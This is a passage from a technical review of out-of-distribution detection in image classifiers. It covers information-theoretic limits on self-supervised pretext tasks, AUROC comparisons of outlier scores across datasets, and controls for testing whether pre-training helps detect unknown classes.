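Exact independence is also rare in real images. For weaker dependence, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can name the class from z. If e is the error rate, K the number of classes, H(y) the uncertainty about the class and H_b(e) the uncertainty about whether an error occurs, then

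H_b(e) + e · log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

With eight equally common symbols, H(y) is 3 bits. If z contains no information about the symbol, the error rate is at least 87.5%. If z contains 1 bit, the minimum falls to about 37%. But detecting an unknown class is easier than naming the class. When two of the eight symbols are unknown, whether a symbol is known amounts to only 0.81 bits of information, so a single bit could be enough if it separated known symbols from unknown ones. The inequality therefore does not show that detection must be poor when z contains little class information.

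The theorem covers only training without labels, so it doesn't apply to pre-training followed by fine-tuning, or to joint training. But the same reasoning applies to labels. If t is the known class instead of the arrow, the best encoder drops every feature that is independent of the class. Adding a pretext task helps only if solving it requires one of these features and that feature distinguishes an unknown class from the known ones.

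To test for label blindness, Yang and colleagues held out a random quarter of the classes in each dataset and repeated this with three splits. This is essentially the usual way of making unknown classes for open set recognition, though they present it as a new kind of benchmark. The table gives the AUROC. The two self-supervised encoders were trained without labels, and the outlier score was SSD's Mahalanobis distance.

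| Dataset | Labels, softmax score | SimCLR | Rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 0.708 | 0.550 | 0.466 |
| Car models | 0.692 | 0.527 | 0.507 |
| Food | 0.788 | 0.644 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.853 | 0.776 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.783 | 0.702 | 0.479 |

Rotation prediction was close to chance on every dataset except CIFAR-10. An upright face looks upright whether it is angry or happy, so the encoder can largely do the task without learning expressions. SimCLR with nearest neighbours scored between 0.981 and 0.998 when CIFAR images served as the unknown inputs for the faces, cars or food. These images differ from the known ones in so many ways that almost any feature distinguishes them.

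The low scores fit the theory, but they do not prove that the representations lacked class information. That information may have been present in directions that contribute little to the distance. Training a linear classifier on the frozen representations would have helped distinguish these cases.

The supervised baseline was not especially strong either. On the same car dataset, Vaze and colleagues reached an AUROC of at least 0.81, even when the unknown cars shared a make and model with a known one. They used 448-pixel images instead of 64-pixel ones, and a network pre-trained with MoCo v2 on photographs of places. So the main advocates of a good classifier also used self-supervised pre-training where labelled data were scarce, although they did not measure its contribution.

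### Rankings that change with the dataset

A result on one pair of datasets may not hold on another. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues compared outlier scores on 16 pairs of known and unknown datasets, using the same network design and training procedure throughout. No score beat any other on all 16 pairs. The ranking also changed when they cut the training data to a tenth.

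| Comparison | Pairs won with all training data | Pairs won with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN against softmax | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against softmax | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| POD against Mahalanobis | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues propose the POD score for small datasets. It averages the squared distances from an input to several examples of each class and takes the smallest average. Each average equals the squared distance from the input to the centroid of those examples plus their spread around it, so POD is close to the centroid rule. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, POD doesn't require estimating how the features vary together, an estimate that is unreliable when there are few examples.

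Two artificial datasets show that the reversals can come from the data alone. In both, the classifiers behind the two scores label every known test point correctly. In the first, the unknown points lie far from all known points and from the boundary between the classes. Softmax confidence is highest there, so the softmax score gets an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point gets 1. In the second, the unknown points lie near the boundary, next to a few stray known points, and the AUROC is 1 for softmax and 0.325 for distance.

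Pre-training can change both where the unknown inputs fall and how the known classes spread, so its apparent benefit may depend on the score. Krumpl and colleagues found that the kind of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of network and score explained another 21%, more than either the network or the score alone. When they left out the outliers most similar to ImageNet, the combination's share rose to 33%. Janiak and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of pre-trained encoders changed with the form of the Mahalanobis distance.

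This matters for the studies by Jia and Chan, who evaluate nearly all their pretext tasks by distance to a centroid. The Android collection is also so small, with only 986 programs, that the tasks might well rank differently under another score.

### Controls for a convincing test

An experiment that could separate the effect of a pretext task from the effect of a better classifier would need the following controls:

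1. **Equal training.** Give the label-only network as many updates as pre-training and fine-tuning together, and access to the same transformed images. Since rotated copies that keep their class label can harm detection, train it both with and without them.
2. **A tuned baseline.** Try equally many settings for both networks. Vaze and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on a fifth of the known training images, which requires no unknown images.
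3. **Comparison at equal accuracy.** Save both networks at several points in training and plot AUROC against closed-set accuracy. If the pre-trained network detects more at the same accuracy, the gain is more than better classification. Computing A_correct separately would show whether the gain remains once misclassified known images are set aside.
4. **Many class splits.** The AUROC of the softmax baseline in *Open-Set Recognition* had a standard deviation of 0.013 across CIFAR-10 splits. If two methods vary independently by that much, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.019, and a gain of 0.01 needs about 15 splits to reach two standard errors. Using the same splits for both methods should reduce this number. Jia and Chan used three.
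5. **Several scores and kinds of unknown class.** Test both networks with at least one score based on class probabilities and one based on distance, and report similar and dissimilar unknown classes separately.
6. **No unknown classes in pre-training.** Pre-train on the known classes alone, or on an outside collection without the held-out classes. Vaze and colleagues chose photographs of places for their tests on birds, cars and aircraft because ImageNet contains some of the same classes. The label-only network should then start from random weights, or from weights learned with the labels of that same collection, depending on whether the question is about pre-training in general or the pretext task in particular.
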